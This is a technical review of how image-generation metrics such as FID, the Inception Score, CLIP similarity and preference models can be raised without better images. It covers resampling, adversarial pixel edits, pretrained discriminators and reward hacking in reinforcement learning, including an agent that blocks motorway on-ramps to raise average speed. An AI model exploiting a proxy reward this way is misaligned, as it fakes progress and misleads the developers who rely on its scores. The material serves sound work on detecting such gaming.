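# Gaming image quality metrics when they become optimization targets

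## Image quality scores and how they become targets

An image generator is a program that produces new pictures, either to resemble a collection of photographs or to match a written description, called a prompt. Developers mostly rely on automatic scores to tell whether one version is better than another, because showing thousands of pictures to people is slow and expensive. On ordinary output, these scores match human opinion reasonably well, but they are also easy to raise. Once someone picks images, steers a generator or trains it to get a higher score, the score can improve while the pictures stay the same or get worse. People call this gaming the score, though it is often unintentional.

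### How generators make images

Many of the older experiments concern generative adversarial networks (GANs), which pair two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives both real and generated images and learns to tell them apart, while the generator adjusts until the discriminator classifies its output as real. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, describe a typical failure in which the generator collapses and produces the same image whatever random numbers it receives. A GAN also doesn't calculate how probable an image is, so evaluators can't use the usual test of a statistical model, which measures how much probability it assigns to real data it has not seen. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, explain that evaluators of such models can use only the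 samples they generate.

Most current text-to-image systems are diffusion models or close relatives of them. Training adds random noise to a real image in many small steps until only noise is left, while a network learns to reverse the process. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise with each pass. The model in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) needed hundreds of passes for a good image; *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) reduced that to about 50. In a text-to-image model, the network also receives the prompt at every pass. Each pass is an opportunity to steer the picture, which a GAN doesn't offer because it turns noise into an image in a single step.

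### Scores for a whole set of images

Salimans and colleagues proposed the Inception Score as a substitute for human raters. It uses Inception, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of a large collection called ImageNet. For each generated image x the network gives a probability to every category y, written p(y|x). Averaging these over all the images gives p(y), the overall mix of categories. The score is

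IS = exp( average over x of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) )

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The score is high when the network is confident about each image and the set as a whole covers many categories. Barratt and Sharma show that it runs from 1 to 1,000, and that a generator reaches the top by drawing a confident verdict for every image and spreading its images evenly over the categories.

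That formula uses no real images and includes no test of whether a picture looks natural. Barratt and Sharma exploited this by starting from random pixels and changing them in steps of 0.001, each time in the direction that raised the network's probability for a chosen category. They cycled through all the categories in turn. The resulting images scored 986, while published models at the time scored around 10. The same procedure applied to the output of a GAN scored 900, and the pictures looked no more natural than before. *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* (2022) reports the opposite failure, in which perturbations of real ImageNet photographs cut their Inception Score from 250.7 to 2.9.

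Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, wanted a score that consults real images, and introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It has been the main yardstick of the field for most of the time since. The computation passes the real images through Inception-v3 and, instead of the category probabilities, takes the 2,048 numbers that the network computes just before them. A network used in this way, to turn an image into a vector of numbers, is a feature extractor or encoder. The vectors of the real images have a mean m and a covariance matrix C, which records how much each number varies and which ones vary together. The vectors of 50,000 generated images have their own mean m′ and covariance C′. Then

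FID = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr( C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½ )

The first term is the squared difference between the means. The second term is zero when the covariances are equal. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The two terms add up to the squared Fréchet distance between two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with those means and covariances. A lower score is better.

Suppose that, on a single feature, the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated images have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.8. The means contribute 0.5² = 0.25 to the distance. The variances are 1 and 0.64, so the second term is 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.04, which is the squared difference of the standard deviations. The distance is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29.

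In the same toy case, a generator that produced only the values −1 and +1, equally often, would have mean 0 and spread 1. Its distance from a real bell curve would therefore be exactly 0, even though it never produced a value near the middle. Heusel and colleagues knew they were matching only two summary statistics. They stopped there "for practical reasons", and chose the Gaussian because it is the maximum-entropy distribution for a given mean and covariance.

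To support FID, they added noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls and black and white specks to photographs of faces, and mixed in unrelated ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily as each kind of damage increased, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or even moved the wrong way. These tests are good evidence that FID detects crude faults. They provide little evidence about what happens when someone searches for changes that lower FID, because nobody had chosen the six kinds of damage with the score in mind.

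In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) use the term "perceptual null space" for changes that alter FID without noticeably altering the images. Such changes can raise FID as well as lower it. *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* describes pixel changes too small to see that raise the FID between ImageNet and an altered copy of it to about 7,900.

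The Fréchet formula also works with encoders other than Inception-v3, and researchers often recompute it with them. Values from different encoders are not comparable, so a later measure, FDr6, divides each distance by the distance for real validation images before averaging over six encoders.

### Scores for a single image

CLIP similarity measures how well an image matches a text, not how good the image looks. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on captioned images to give matching images and texts similar vectors. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is highest when they point the same way.

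Aesthetic predictors score how good an image looks. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual one is a small network that takes CLIP's image features and predicts how people would rate the image. The network does not use the prompt.

Preference models try to capture both at once. Their training data consist of choices: people see two images for the same prompt and pick the better one. Hong and colleagues note that PickScore and HPSv2 are versions of CLIP with further training on such data, while ImageReward starts from BLIP, another network that relates images to text. The standard way to learn from choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, place at the root of most preference-based training. It gives each item a score s and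 sets

P(A beats B) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( s(B) − s(A) ) )

If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises this to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, a single preference score has no meaning on its own. The data cover only the kinds of image that people were shown, so the network has to extrapolate for images unlike those.

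Other scorers each use a rule to check one narrow fact about an image. For example, a text recogniser can test whether a shop sign shows the words in the prompt, and an object detector can count the cats in a picture.

Metrics that score a set of images can be gamed differently from metrics that score single images. One image among 50,000 barely changes FID, so to see which parts of an image affect it, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had to compute the statistics of 49,999 images in advance and then measure the effect of adding one more. A developer can lower FID by changing the mix of images, meaning how often each kind appears, without altering any image. CLIP similarity and PickScore score each image separately, without regard to the mix, and the developer reports the average. A generator that found one high-scoring image for a prompt could therefore repeat it forever without lowering its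 average.

### Selection, guidance and training

The mildest way to turn a score into a target is to generate many images, or many versions of a model, and keep the ones with the best scores. Salimans and colleagues did this with images in the paper that proposed the Inception Score. Paid annotators could tell the generated images from real photographs 78.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers kept only the top 1% of images by Inception Score, the figure fell to 71.4%, a real but modest gain. They also warned that optimizing the score directly would instead produce adversarial examples, images altered so that a network gives a confident wrong answer.

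Selection is often less visible than that. Barratt and Sharma note that some researchers use a score to decide when to stop training, which settings to use or which architecture to build. They add that a research community also selects on a score when it promotes the models with the best numbers, though they expected this to matter only over a long time. Heusel and colleagues, who introduced FID, used a falling FID as one sign that a learning rate was working, and stopped training when the best models' FID no longer fell. Three years later, Ho and colleagues reported an Inception Score of 9.46 and a record FID of 3.17 in the abstract of their paper on diffusion models.

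Guidance changes a picture while a diffusion model is generating it. Most scorers are neural networks, so a program can compute the gradient, the small change to the image that would raise the score fastest, and add a little of it at each sampling step. The generator's parameters don't change. Unlike selection, guidance can produce pictures that the generator would not have made otherwise. It uses the same kind of gradient that Barratt and Sharma used to get from noise to a score of 986.

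Training changes the generator itself. The score becomes a reward, meaning a number that an optimizer tries to raise, and the generator's parameters shift until high-reward images become common. Some methods send the scorer's gradient back through the generator. Others use reinforcement learning, which generates a batch of images, compares their rewards and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement learning doesn't need the scorer's gradient, so even a text recogniser can supply the reward. Training can optimize the score far more strongly than choosing among a few samples, and it affects every image the model makes afterwards.

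### What counts as reward hacking

Any score used as a reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality people actually want. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, a paper on training diffusion models by reinforcement learning, give a formal test for when the stand-in fails. Write R for the true reward, R̃ for the proxy, and J(π, R) for the average true reward of the images that a model π produces. The proxy is hackable if

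J(π, R) < J(base, R) for some π that maximizes J(π, R̃)

Here "base" is the generator before optimization. In words, at least one model with the best possible proxy score is worse than the base model by the standard that matters.

He and colleagues took the definition from *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) but left out its condition that the proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base model's own output. Without that condition, someone could "hack" a score that was simply the negative of the true reward, which nobody would call a proxy. The plainest example in *Correlated Proxies* comes from a traffic simulator. Among ordinary drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. But a program that controls some of the cars and maximizes average speed learns to block the on-ramps, so that the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramp wait indefinitely.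 The true reward, which is the negative of total commuting time, fell from about −2,280 to −57,380.

A hackable proxy has a different fault from a noisy one. If a score equals true quality plus an error unrelated to the image, the top-scoring images may be worse than their scores suggest, but on average they will be no worse than images picked at random. Scoring more images also averages the error away. A hackable proxy's errors depend on the image, so an optimizer can exploit them, and stronger optimization makes the result worse. Wang and colleagues describe how a higher proxy reward usually goes with better quality early in training, but strong optimization then moves the model towards outputs that the scorer's training data barely covered, where superficial features determine the score. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with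 a curve in which the true reward rises and then falls while the proxy keeps rising.

Skalse and colleagues also offer a much stricter definition, under which a proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank at least one pair of models in opposite orders. They prove that, when all probabilistic policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. No practical image score could meet this condition, so the definition is a useful warning but a poor way to tell good scores from bad ones. Comparing with the base model separates them better, but it would not count a model as hacked if its quality rose and then fell halfway back. Hong and colleagues use the term more broadly, for raising a reward without improving the images. That wider sense fits most of the experiments on image scores, where the score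 commonly rises a lot with little or no visible improvement.

### Tests for a hollow gain

Nobody can compute the true reward of an image generator, so researchers estimate it indirectly. The easiest way is to use held-out metrics, which are scores that played no part in the optimization. He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model, to render legible text, using a text recogniser as the reward and no constraint to keep the model close to its starting point. After 600 steps, the reward had risen from 0.58 to 0.93, but all five held-out measures of looks, preference or prompt match had dropped. These included the aesthetic predictor, which fell from 5.07 to 4.67, and the preference model HPSv3, which fell from 9.70 to 8.11. A drop in one score could be a quirk of that scorer, but the simplest explanation for a drop in all five is that the pictures got worse.

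When a held-out scorer also improves, the result is harder to interpret, because scorers can share weaknesses. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues discarded generated faces until the mix of Inception's top categories matched that of real photographs, which lowered FID by 11.3%. When they replaced Inception-v3 with ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, the distance still fell by 8.5%, which could be mistaken for confirmation of the gain. With CLIP or with SwAV, an encoder that learned without ImageNet's labels, it fell by only 0.7%. Preference models can also share blind spots. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, one sound and one with a visible defect such as a distorted object, and counted how often each scorer favoured the sound one. HPS did so in 53% of pairs, barely better than chance, and the aesthetic predictor in 42%. They picked the pairs to expose this weakness, so the percentages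 do not describe scorers in general, but a model that learns to draw deformed hands clearly could pass several held-out checks at once.

A metric can also stop being held out without anyone saying so. He et al. list the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward among their "unseen" scores, but their method uses both during training to decide which images to penalize. This does not affect the plain text-rendering run above, which used neither, but it makes both scores weaker evidence for the remedy.

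Blind human comparison tests more directly how images look to people. People choose between images from two generators, or between a generated image and a real one, without knowing which is which. Their accuracy depends heavily on who they are and what they know. In a test by Salimans and colleagues, paid online workers correctly told generated images from photographs 78.7% of the time, while the researchers themselves got more than 95% right. Telling annotators about their mistakes also changed the results drastically, because they learned what to look for and became harsher. Raters who see "no visible difference" may therefore have been hurried. And a person who judges one image or one pair at a time will not notice that the generator makes the same picture for everyone, or that it has copied its training photographs.

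Diversity measures cover part of that gap. He and colleagues generate a group of images, convert each to a feature vector and average the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) over all pairs. In the text-rendering run, this average fell from 21.84 to 18.15. However, a generator that broke every picture in a different way could also score very well. When He and colleagues include diversity in their own training reward, they count it only for images that score above their group's average, so that the model cannot earn credit for malformed pictures just because they are unusual.

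## Lowering FID without improving a single image

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues cut a trained face generator's FID from 5.30 to 1.78 by changing which of its images went into the calculation, without retraining the generator or altering any image. A drop that large would normally count as a major breakthrough. FID therefore has a large perceptual null space, meaning the score can change substantially while the quality of the images stays the same. Much of this space comes from Inception-v3's original training to classify photographs into ImageNet categories.

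### Seat belts in a dataset of faces

Inception-v3 computes its class scores from the same 2,048 features that FID uses. Each score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which mathematicians call an affine map:

s = Wf + b

Here f is the list of features, s is the list of class scores, and W and b are fixed numbers inside the network. If the features of a set of images have mean m and covariance C, the class scores have mean Wm + b and covariance WCWᵀ. Two sets with an FID of zero must therefore have the same average score for every ImageNet category and the same covariance between scores.

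The algebra doesn't guarantee the reverse, because there are about twice as many features as categories. But when Kynkäänniemi and colleagues computed the distance both ways for training snapshots of StyleGAN2, a GAN, they found a nearly perfect correlation. They caution that this may not hold for other architectures.

Most of their experiments used FFHQ, a collection of face photographs. ImageNet has no category for a person or a face, so Inception classifies each portrait as something else, usually an accessory such as "seat belt", "bow tie" or "mortarboard". The researchers call these poorly fitting categories fringe classes. To get a very low FID on FFHQ, a generator has to produce images that Inception classifies as "seat belt" about as often as it does the real photographs.

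### Which parts of a picture move FID

To see where in a picture FID gets its information, they drew heatmaps of the effect of adding that picture to a set of 49,999 others. Just before the 2,048 features, Inception produces 2,048 grids of 8 × 8 numbers, each recording where in the picture one pattern occurs. The average of a grid is one feature. If A_k is the k-th grid, the heatmap is

map = Σ α_k A_k, where α_k = average over the 64 cells of (∂FID/∂A_k)²

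The derivative measures how much FID would change if the grid changed, and squaring it makes increases and decreases count equally. FID uses only the grid's average, so the derivative is the same for all 64 cells. The weight α_k therefore measures how much a feature matters to FID, while the grid shows where the feature appears in the image.

On FFHQ, the bright areas of the heatmaps were mostly outside the face. They coincided with where the object in Inception's top category would be, although the method does not use that category. The average over 50,000 generated faces showed the same pattern. On cat photographs, the heatmaps highlighted the animal much more often, since ImageNet has several categories of cat, but they still highlighted background objects such as washbasins. To check the heatmaps, the researchers added noise to either the more important or the less important half of the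 pixels. Noise in the more important half raised FID more.

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) applied the method to other encoders in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics and their unfair treatment*. They confirmed that Inception typically responds most to parts of FFHQ pictures outside the face. A newer classifier, trained on a larger version of ImageNet, had similar problems. CLIP responded mainly to features such as eyes and lips, while DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels, usually responded to the structure of the whole image.

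### Matching the top category

If FID depends so much on ImageNet categories, matching how often each one occurs in the real and generated images should lower it. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues did this to get the 11.3% drop mentioned earlier, from 5.30 to 4.70. They counted Inception's top category for each of 50,000 real photographs, used the counts as quotas, and discarded any generated face whose category was already full. The same procedure lowered FID by 8% to 11% on four other datasets.

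In a simplified example, Inception has only two categories, "seat belt" and "other", and FID uses a single feature that is 1 for a seat belt and 0 otherwise. Seat belts appear in 20% of the real photographs and 10% of the generated ones. The means differ by 0.1, which adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the distance. The standard deviations are √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4 and √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, and their difference adds another 0.1² = 0.01, so the distance is 0.02.

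We now generate 250 pictures, 25 with a seat belt and 225 without, and keep 10 of the first kind and 40 of the second. Seat belts appear in 20% of the 50 we kept, and the distance is exactly 0. No picture has changed, and a distorted face with a seat belt was as likely to be kept as a perfect one.

This is a genuine gain in one sense, because a generator that draws too few seat belts does differ from the data, and FID is supposed to measure the whole set. But if the set had become much more like the real photographs in general, distances computed with encoders that never learned ImageNet's categories should have fallen too, and those computed with CLIP and SwAV barely did.

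### Matching all the features at once

The quotas use only one category per picture. To match everything that FID measures, the researchers generated 250,000 candidates and gave each picture i a weight w_i. They then searched for the weights that minimize

‖m − m(w)‖² + Tr( C + C(w) − 2(C C(w))^½ )

This is the FID formula with m′ and C′ replaced by m(w) and C(w), the mean and covariance of the candidates when each picture counts in proportion to its weight. In the seat-belt example, one solution gives every picture with a seat belt 2.25 times the weight of the others. Solving the full problem took about 100,000 steps of gradient descent, or two days on one graphics processor. The researchers then drew 50,000 pictures from the pool using the weights as probabilities, so the same picture could appear more than once.

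The table gives the change in FID, and the change in Fréchet distance that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured with other encoders on the same selected images.

| Dataset | FID before | FID after | Change in FID | ResNet-50 | SwAV | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (FFHQ) | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66.4% | −37.0% | −12.7% | −4.3% |
| Cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | −63.0% | −41.8% | −9.4% | −10.7% |
| Cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | −62.7% | −33.1% | −10.0% | −5.4% |
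| Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −72.3% | −38.5% | −16.7% | −11.1% |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | −42.2% | −17.1% | −5.8% | −4.9% |

ResNet-50 is also an ImageNet classifier, which explains why its distance fell so much more than those of SwAV and CLIP. The cats are a useful case. ImageNet covers cats well and the heatmaps mostly landed on them, yet FID still fell by 63%. The null space is therefore not confined to datasets whose subjects ImageNet lacks. (For the dogs, the researchers had only 4,678 real photographs and used 25,000 candidates.)

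The weights do not seem to have lowered FID mainly by filtering out bad pictures. The researchers compared random samples from the 10% of faces with the largest weights and the 10% with the smallest. Both groups contained realistic faces and faces with obvious artifacts, in roughly equal proportions. They judged this by eye, without a blind test, and they allow that the set may have improved slightly, but a slight improvement would not explain why FID fell by two thirds.

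The resampling study's choice of held-out encoders is a weaker point. Stein and colleagues asked over 1,000 people to tell real images from generated ones, and compared their 207,000 judgements with scores from many encoders. SwAV and the small version of CLIP, both used in the resampling study, were poor substitutes for human judgement, while DINOv2 did much better.

Veeramacheneni, Wolter and colleagues (2023), in *Fréchet Wavelet Distance*, later repeated the weighted resampling on FFHQ and also measured the distance in DINOv2 features. FID fell by 52.5%, but the DINOv2 distance fell by only 1.5%. Their own score, which replaces the trained encoder with fixed filters that split an image into frequency bands, got 18% worse. These results considerably strengthen the original conclusion.

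### How many categories it takes

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also tested how much of the drop came from the categories themselves. They replaced each picture's features with a list of ones and zeros, with ones marking its N most probable categories, and optimized the weights to match those lists. They then measured the ordinary FID of the selected pictures.

FID fell steeply even for small N and levelled off slightly above the 1.78 from matching the features directly, while the distance in CLIP features stayed almost constant. Using N categories from the middle of each picture's ranking instead had a much weaker effect. FID on FFHQ therefore depends largely on which few categories Inception ranks highest and on which of them occur together.

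Replacing the Fréchet formula doesn't solve this. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) compares the same Inception features without assuming that they follow a Gaussian distribution. The weights that minimized FID on FFHQ also cut KID by 87.5%, although nobody had optimized them for KID. A KID variant that is sensitive to every difference between two distributions fell by 88.1%.

### Altering pixels instead of the selection

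The formula does have a weakness of its own, as the toy generator that produced only −1 and +1 showed. Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, extend that example to all 2,048 features. Let u_i be the directions in which the real features vary independently, and λ_i the variance along each. They place two target points on each direction, at

m ± √Tr(C) · u_i, each with probability λ_i / (2 Tr(C))

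These 4,096 points have exactly the mean and covariance of the real data, so their FID is zero. The researchers then made 4,096 copies of a single image and adjusted each copy's pixels to bring its features close to one of these points. The changes were invisible, but they cut FID to 11.2% of its starting value, removing most of the penalty for repeating one image. The researchers report only this ratio, and a set of identical images presumably starts with a terrible FID, so the final FID may still have been poor.

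The attack is easier when the images don't have to look like anything. *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* describes starting each image from random pixels and adjusting them until its Inception features resembled those of a real photograph. The images still looked like noise, but their FID to ImageNet was 1.05.

No ordinary developer would do this by accident. Resampling is a much weaker attack, but it uses normal images from a normal generator, so it is closer to what can go wrong in an honest comparison.

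### When it happens by accident

Veeramacheneni and colleagues found a likely example when they compared two published models, Ho and colleagues' diffusion model DDPM and a GAN called StyleSwin. They had not tuned either model for FID. They compared the models on the celebrity portraits of CelebA-HQ and a collection of church photographs.

| | CelebA-HQ: DDPM | CelebA-HQ: StyleSwin | Churches: DDPM | Churches: StyleSwin |
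|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 19.10 | 23.26 | 9.48 | 3.19 |
| Distance in DINOv2 features | 341.8 | 255.4 | 454.4 | 436.0 |
| Fréchet Wavelet Distance | 4.70 | 1.53 | 3.55 | 2.84 |

Lower is better in every row, and StyleSwin scores lower than DDPM on everything except FID on CelebA-HQ. The researchers compared the mix of Inception's top categories in each set of images and found that on CelebA-HQ, DDPM's mix was closer to that of the real images than StyleSwin's was. On the churches, the two models' mixes were very similar, and FID ranked the models the same way as the other scores. They think StyleSwin makes better pictures on both datasets, and that DDPM's FID is lower on faces because its mix of categories is closer to the real one.

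The explanation fits well, but the evidence is indirect because their human raters didn't judge this pair of models. Resampling StyleSwin's faces to match the real categories would have tested the idea directly. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues report a similar problem with Projected FastGAN, whose discriminator contains a network pretrained on ImageNet.

Even simpler details can change FID by amounts that look like progress. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* gives an FID of 5.30 for its StyleGAN2 faces with the official Inception network and 3.69 with the version in the PyTorch software library. With 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images instead of 50,000 of each, the same generator scores 11.65. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) reports that, for a StyleGAN2 trained on JPEG-compressed photographs, lightly compressing the output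 improved FID from 4.00 to 3.48. Compression discards detail from every image but makes the set more like the compressed training photographs.

### Where FID is still useful

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues do not recommend abandoning FID. They consider it dependable for following a single training run, and they treat a very high value as a reliable sign that training has failed. When a small change, such as adjusting a setting, improves FID, the pictures generally seem to get better too. They cite conversations with people who had trained over 10,000 models. FID is less reliable for comparing different architectures or training methods, because one of them may happen to reproduce the fringe classes better. For these comparisons, they advise checking the gain with an encoder that did not learn from ImageNet's labels. *Improving Statistical Fidelity for Neural Image Compression with Implicit Local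 Likelihood Models* (2023) follows this advice by recomputing its results with SwAV, and the improvement held up.

The claim about small changes now looks too generous for some datasets. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, varied only the number of denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 15 to 50. More steps generally raised the pictures' scores on ImageReward, a model of human preference. FID also improved on FFHQ and CelebA-HQ, but it got worse on ImageNet and on COCO and Flickr30K, two collections of varied everyday photographs. A developer who chose the number of steps by FID on COCO would have picked pictures with lower ImageReward scores. Because ImageReward only models human preference, this is good evidence that the two scores conflict but weaker evidence about what people would see.

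*What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) traced two thirds of the rise on COCO to a single direction among the 2,048 features. This direction runs from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one subject, and extra steps moved the output further towards the simple end. A similar direction also contributed most with DINOv2, so changing the encoder doesn't remove the influence of the mix of images.

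Lee and Pak suggest using FID with datasets whose images resemble one another, such as FFHQ. That is reasonable for comparing ordinary settings of one generator. But resampling cut FID by two thirds on FFHQ, so the advice fails once someone selects images by their effect on FID.

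## Pretrained networks inside GAN discriminators

A generator can also get an undeservedly low FID when nobody selects images or trains on the score. In an ordinary GAN, the discriminator learns from scratch to tell real images from generated ones. Around 2021, researchers began building discriminators on top of pretrained object-recognition networks, often ones trained on ImageNet's categories, as Inception-v3 was. The generator then learns from one ImageNet classifier and gets its score from another. If both respond to seat belts and bow ties, the generator may learn to produce those accessories in the right proportions, which lowers FID even if the faces get no better.

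### How Projected GAN works

Sauer, Chitta and colleagues (2021), in *Projected GANs Converge Faster*, passed every image, real or generated, through EfficientNet-Lite1, a compact ImageNet classifier with frozen parameters. They took features from four of its layers, from a grid of 64 × 64 positions early in the network to one of 8 × 8 near the end, and gave each layer its own small discriminator. In its basic form, the training objective is

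min over G, max over D of Σ_l [ average of log D_l(P_l(x)) + average of log(1 − D_l(P_l(G(z)))) ]

Here x is a real image, and G(z) is the image the generator makes from random numbers z. P_l turns an image into the features of layer l, and D_l is the probability, estimated by that layer's discriminator, that the image is real. Training adjusts the discriminators to raise the sum and the generator to lower it, while P_l stays fixed.

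Attaching discriminators directly to all four layers gave an FID 15% higher than an ordinary pixel discriminator. The researchers suspected that each discriminator relied on only a few features, so they first used fixed random weights to combine all the features at each position into new ones, then used more random filters to blend the coarser grids into the finer ones. The first step brought FID down to 77% of the pixel discriminator's, and both steps together brought it down to 24%.

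Sauer and colleagues prove that, if training reached its ideal end point, real and generated images would have the same distribution of features in all four projections. The proof does not directly cover Inception's features, but Inception and EfficientNet were trained on the same task. With both mixing steps, the Fréchet distances in EfficientNet's own layers were between 13% and 26% of those for a separate GAN with an ordinary pixel discriminator. FID, which uses Inception and so a network not involved in training, was lower by about as much. Better images would also lower both measures, so this shows only that gains measured with one classifier carry over to the other.

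### Lower FID in less time

The new model uses the generator from FastGAN, a design that trains quickly, so it is known as Projected FastGAN or simply Projected GAN. On church photographs, it passed StyleGAN2's best FID after 1.1 million training images, while StyleGAN2 had needed 88 million to reach that score. This cut training from five days to under three hours. With more training, Projected GAN's FID reached 1.59, against 3.39 for StyleGAN2.

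In *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training*, Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) kept the ordinary discriminator and added frozen networks beside it, each with a small trainable classifier on top. They chose from eight networks, including CLIP and DINO (an encoder trained without labels). They tested how accurately a linear classifier could tell real from generated images using each network's features, and added the network with the highest accuracy. After more training, they repeated the test and added another, up to three in total.

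Adding pretrained networks to the discriminator lowered StyleGAN2's FID on full datasets from 6.86 to 3.98 for cats and from 4.28 to 1.72 for churches, but left it unchanged for FFHQ faces. When trained from scratch, StyleGAN2 with these networks reached a similar FID in less than half the time. With 1,000 face photographs, adding CLIP cut FID from 19.57 to 11.63, while the same network with random weights only cut it to 19.10, so most of the gain came from pretraining.

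*StyleGAN-XL* (Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger, 2022) applied projected training to ImageNet. Its discriminators used two frozen ImageNet classifiers, and a third classifier penalized the generator for images it did not recognize as the intended category. At 256 × 256 pixels, the model had an FID of 2.30, compared with 3.94 for the strongest version of the diffusion model ADM. At 512 × 512, it took 400 GPU-days of training to match ADM's FID, compared with 1,914 for ADM.

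In short test runs, the third classifier raised the Inception Score from 56.72 to 86.21, but FID fell only from 12.43 to 12.24. The paper takes the higher Inception Score as a sign of better pictures. That is weak evidence, because the Inception Score rewards confident classification and the new penalty trains the generator to produce images that are classified confidently.

The researchers worried about training on their own evaluation metric, so they also computed the Fréchet distance in an Inception network with random weights, which had never learned any categories. StyleGAN-XL still beat ADM, with distances of 7.06 versus 11.86 at the smaller size and 51.54 versus 210.83 at the larger. Label leakage can't easily explain this result, though it is hard to say what visible property a random network measures.

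### Distorted faces at the same FID

The low scores look least deserved on FFHQ. In the Projected GAN paper, Sauer and colleagues report that their model produces faces with wrong proportions and artifacts, even at a record FID. They also ran a study in which 28 people looked at pairs of sheets with nine images each and chose the sheet that looked more like the real data. Some sheets came from StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 that works better on small datasets. The table shows each model's share of all wins, with the remaining wins going to FastGAN and real images.

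| Dataset | FID: StyleGAN2-ADA | FID: Projected GAN | Wins: StyleGAN2-ADA | Wins: Projected GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (FFHQ) | 7.32 | 3.39 | 32% | 5% |
| Churches | 5.85 | 1.59 | 16% | 9% |
| Landscapes | 15.99 | 6.92 | 21% | 17% |
| Street scenes | 8.35 | 3.41 | 17% | 15% |
| Bedrooms | 11.53 | 1.52 | 5% | 16% |
| Flowers | 21.66 | 13.86 | 17% | 25% |
| Paintings | 43.07 | 27.96 | 16% | 28% |
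| Rendered shapes (CLEVR) | 10.17 | 0.89 | 14% | 42% |
| Pokémon | 40.38 | 26.36 | 10% | 38% |
| Dogs | 60.90 | 17.88 | 4% | 55% |

Projected GAN had the lower FID on all ten datasets, but participants chose its images less often on four of them. Each participant saw three pairs per dataset, so each row is based on about 84 judgements, and the small differences for landscapes and street scenes may be noise. The difference for faces is too large to be noise. But participants chose the projected model's dogs more often than real photographs, possibly because many photographs in that dataset are blurry or badly compressed.

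Kynkäänniemi and colleagues again used faces to compare Projected FastGAN, trained on FFHQ with its default settings, with StyleGAN2, this time at roughly equal FID. They also made sure that the models had similar recall, a measure of how much of the real data's variety a generator reproduces. In their initial measurements, Projected FastGAN had slightly better FID (4.71 against 5.63) and slightly lower recall (0.42 against 0.46), but its random samples contained far more distorted faces. Consistent with this difference, the distance in CLIP features was about 40% lower for StyleGAN2 (2.90 against 4.87).

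Here the CLIP distance changed a lot, and the pictures were visibly different. This also answers a possible objection to their resampling experiments, that the CLIP distance barely changed there only because CLIP distances don't change much in general.

### How much of the gain is leakage

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues attribute the undeserved part of the FID improvement to an accidental leak of information. They think the pretrained network makes the generator copy the ImageNet-like aspects of the training photographs more closely, which improves FID. They claim only that "at least some" of the improvement arises this way, and they don't consider ImageNet pretraining a bad idea in itself.

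The explanation is plausible, but their evidence for it is indirect, because they infer the leak from the conflict between FID and the CLIP distance. They did not check whether Projected FastGAN's mix of ImageNet categories was closer to that of the real photographs. Veeramacheneni and colleagues later did this check for DDPM and StyleSwin. The two generators also have different architectures, so the pretrained discriminator is not the only difference between them.

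Some results are evidence against leakage. When Sauer and colleagues replaced an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in the discriminator with one trained by CLIP's method on captioned images, FID on churches improved from 4.40 to 3.80, so ImageNet's labels are not necessary for a low FID. They also compared models on faces using other distances. The distance computed with CLIP features was lower for Projected GAN (7.55) than for StyleGAN2-ADA (10.3). Projected GAN also did better with SwAV features and with a distance that compares small image patches without a neural network.

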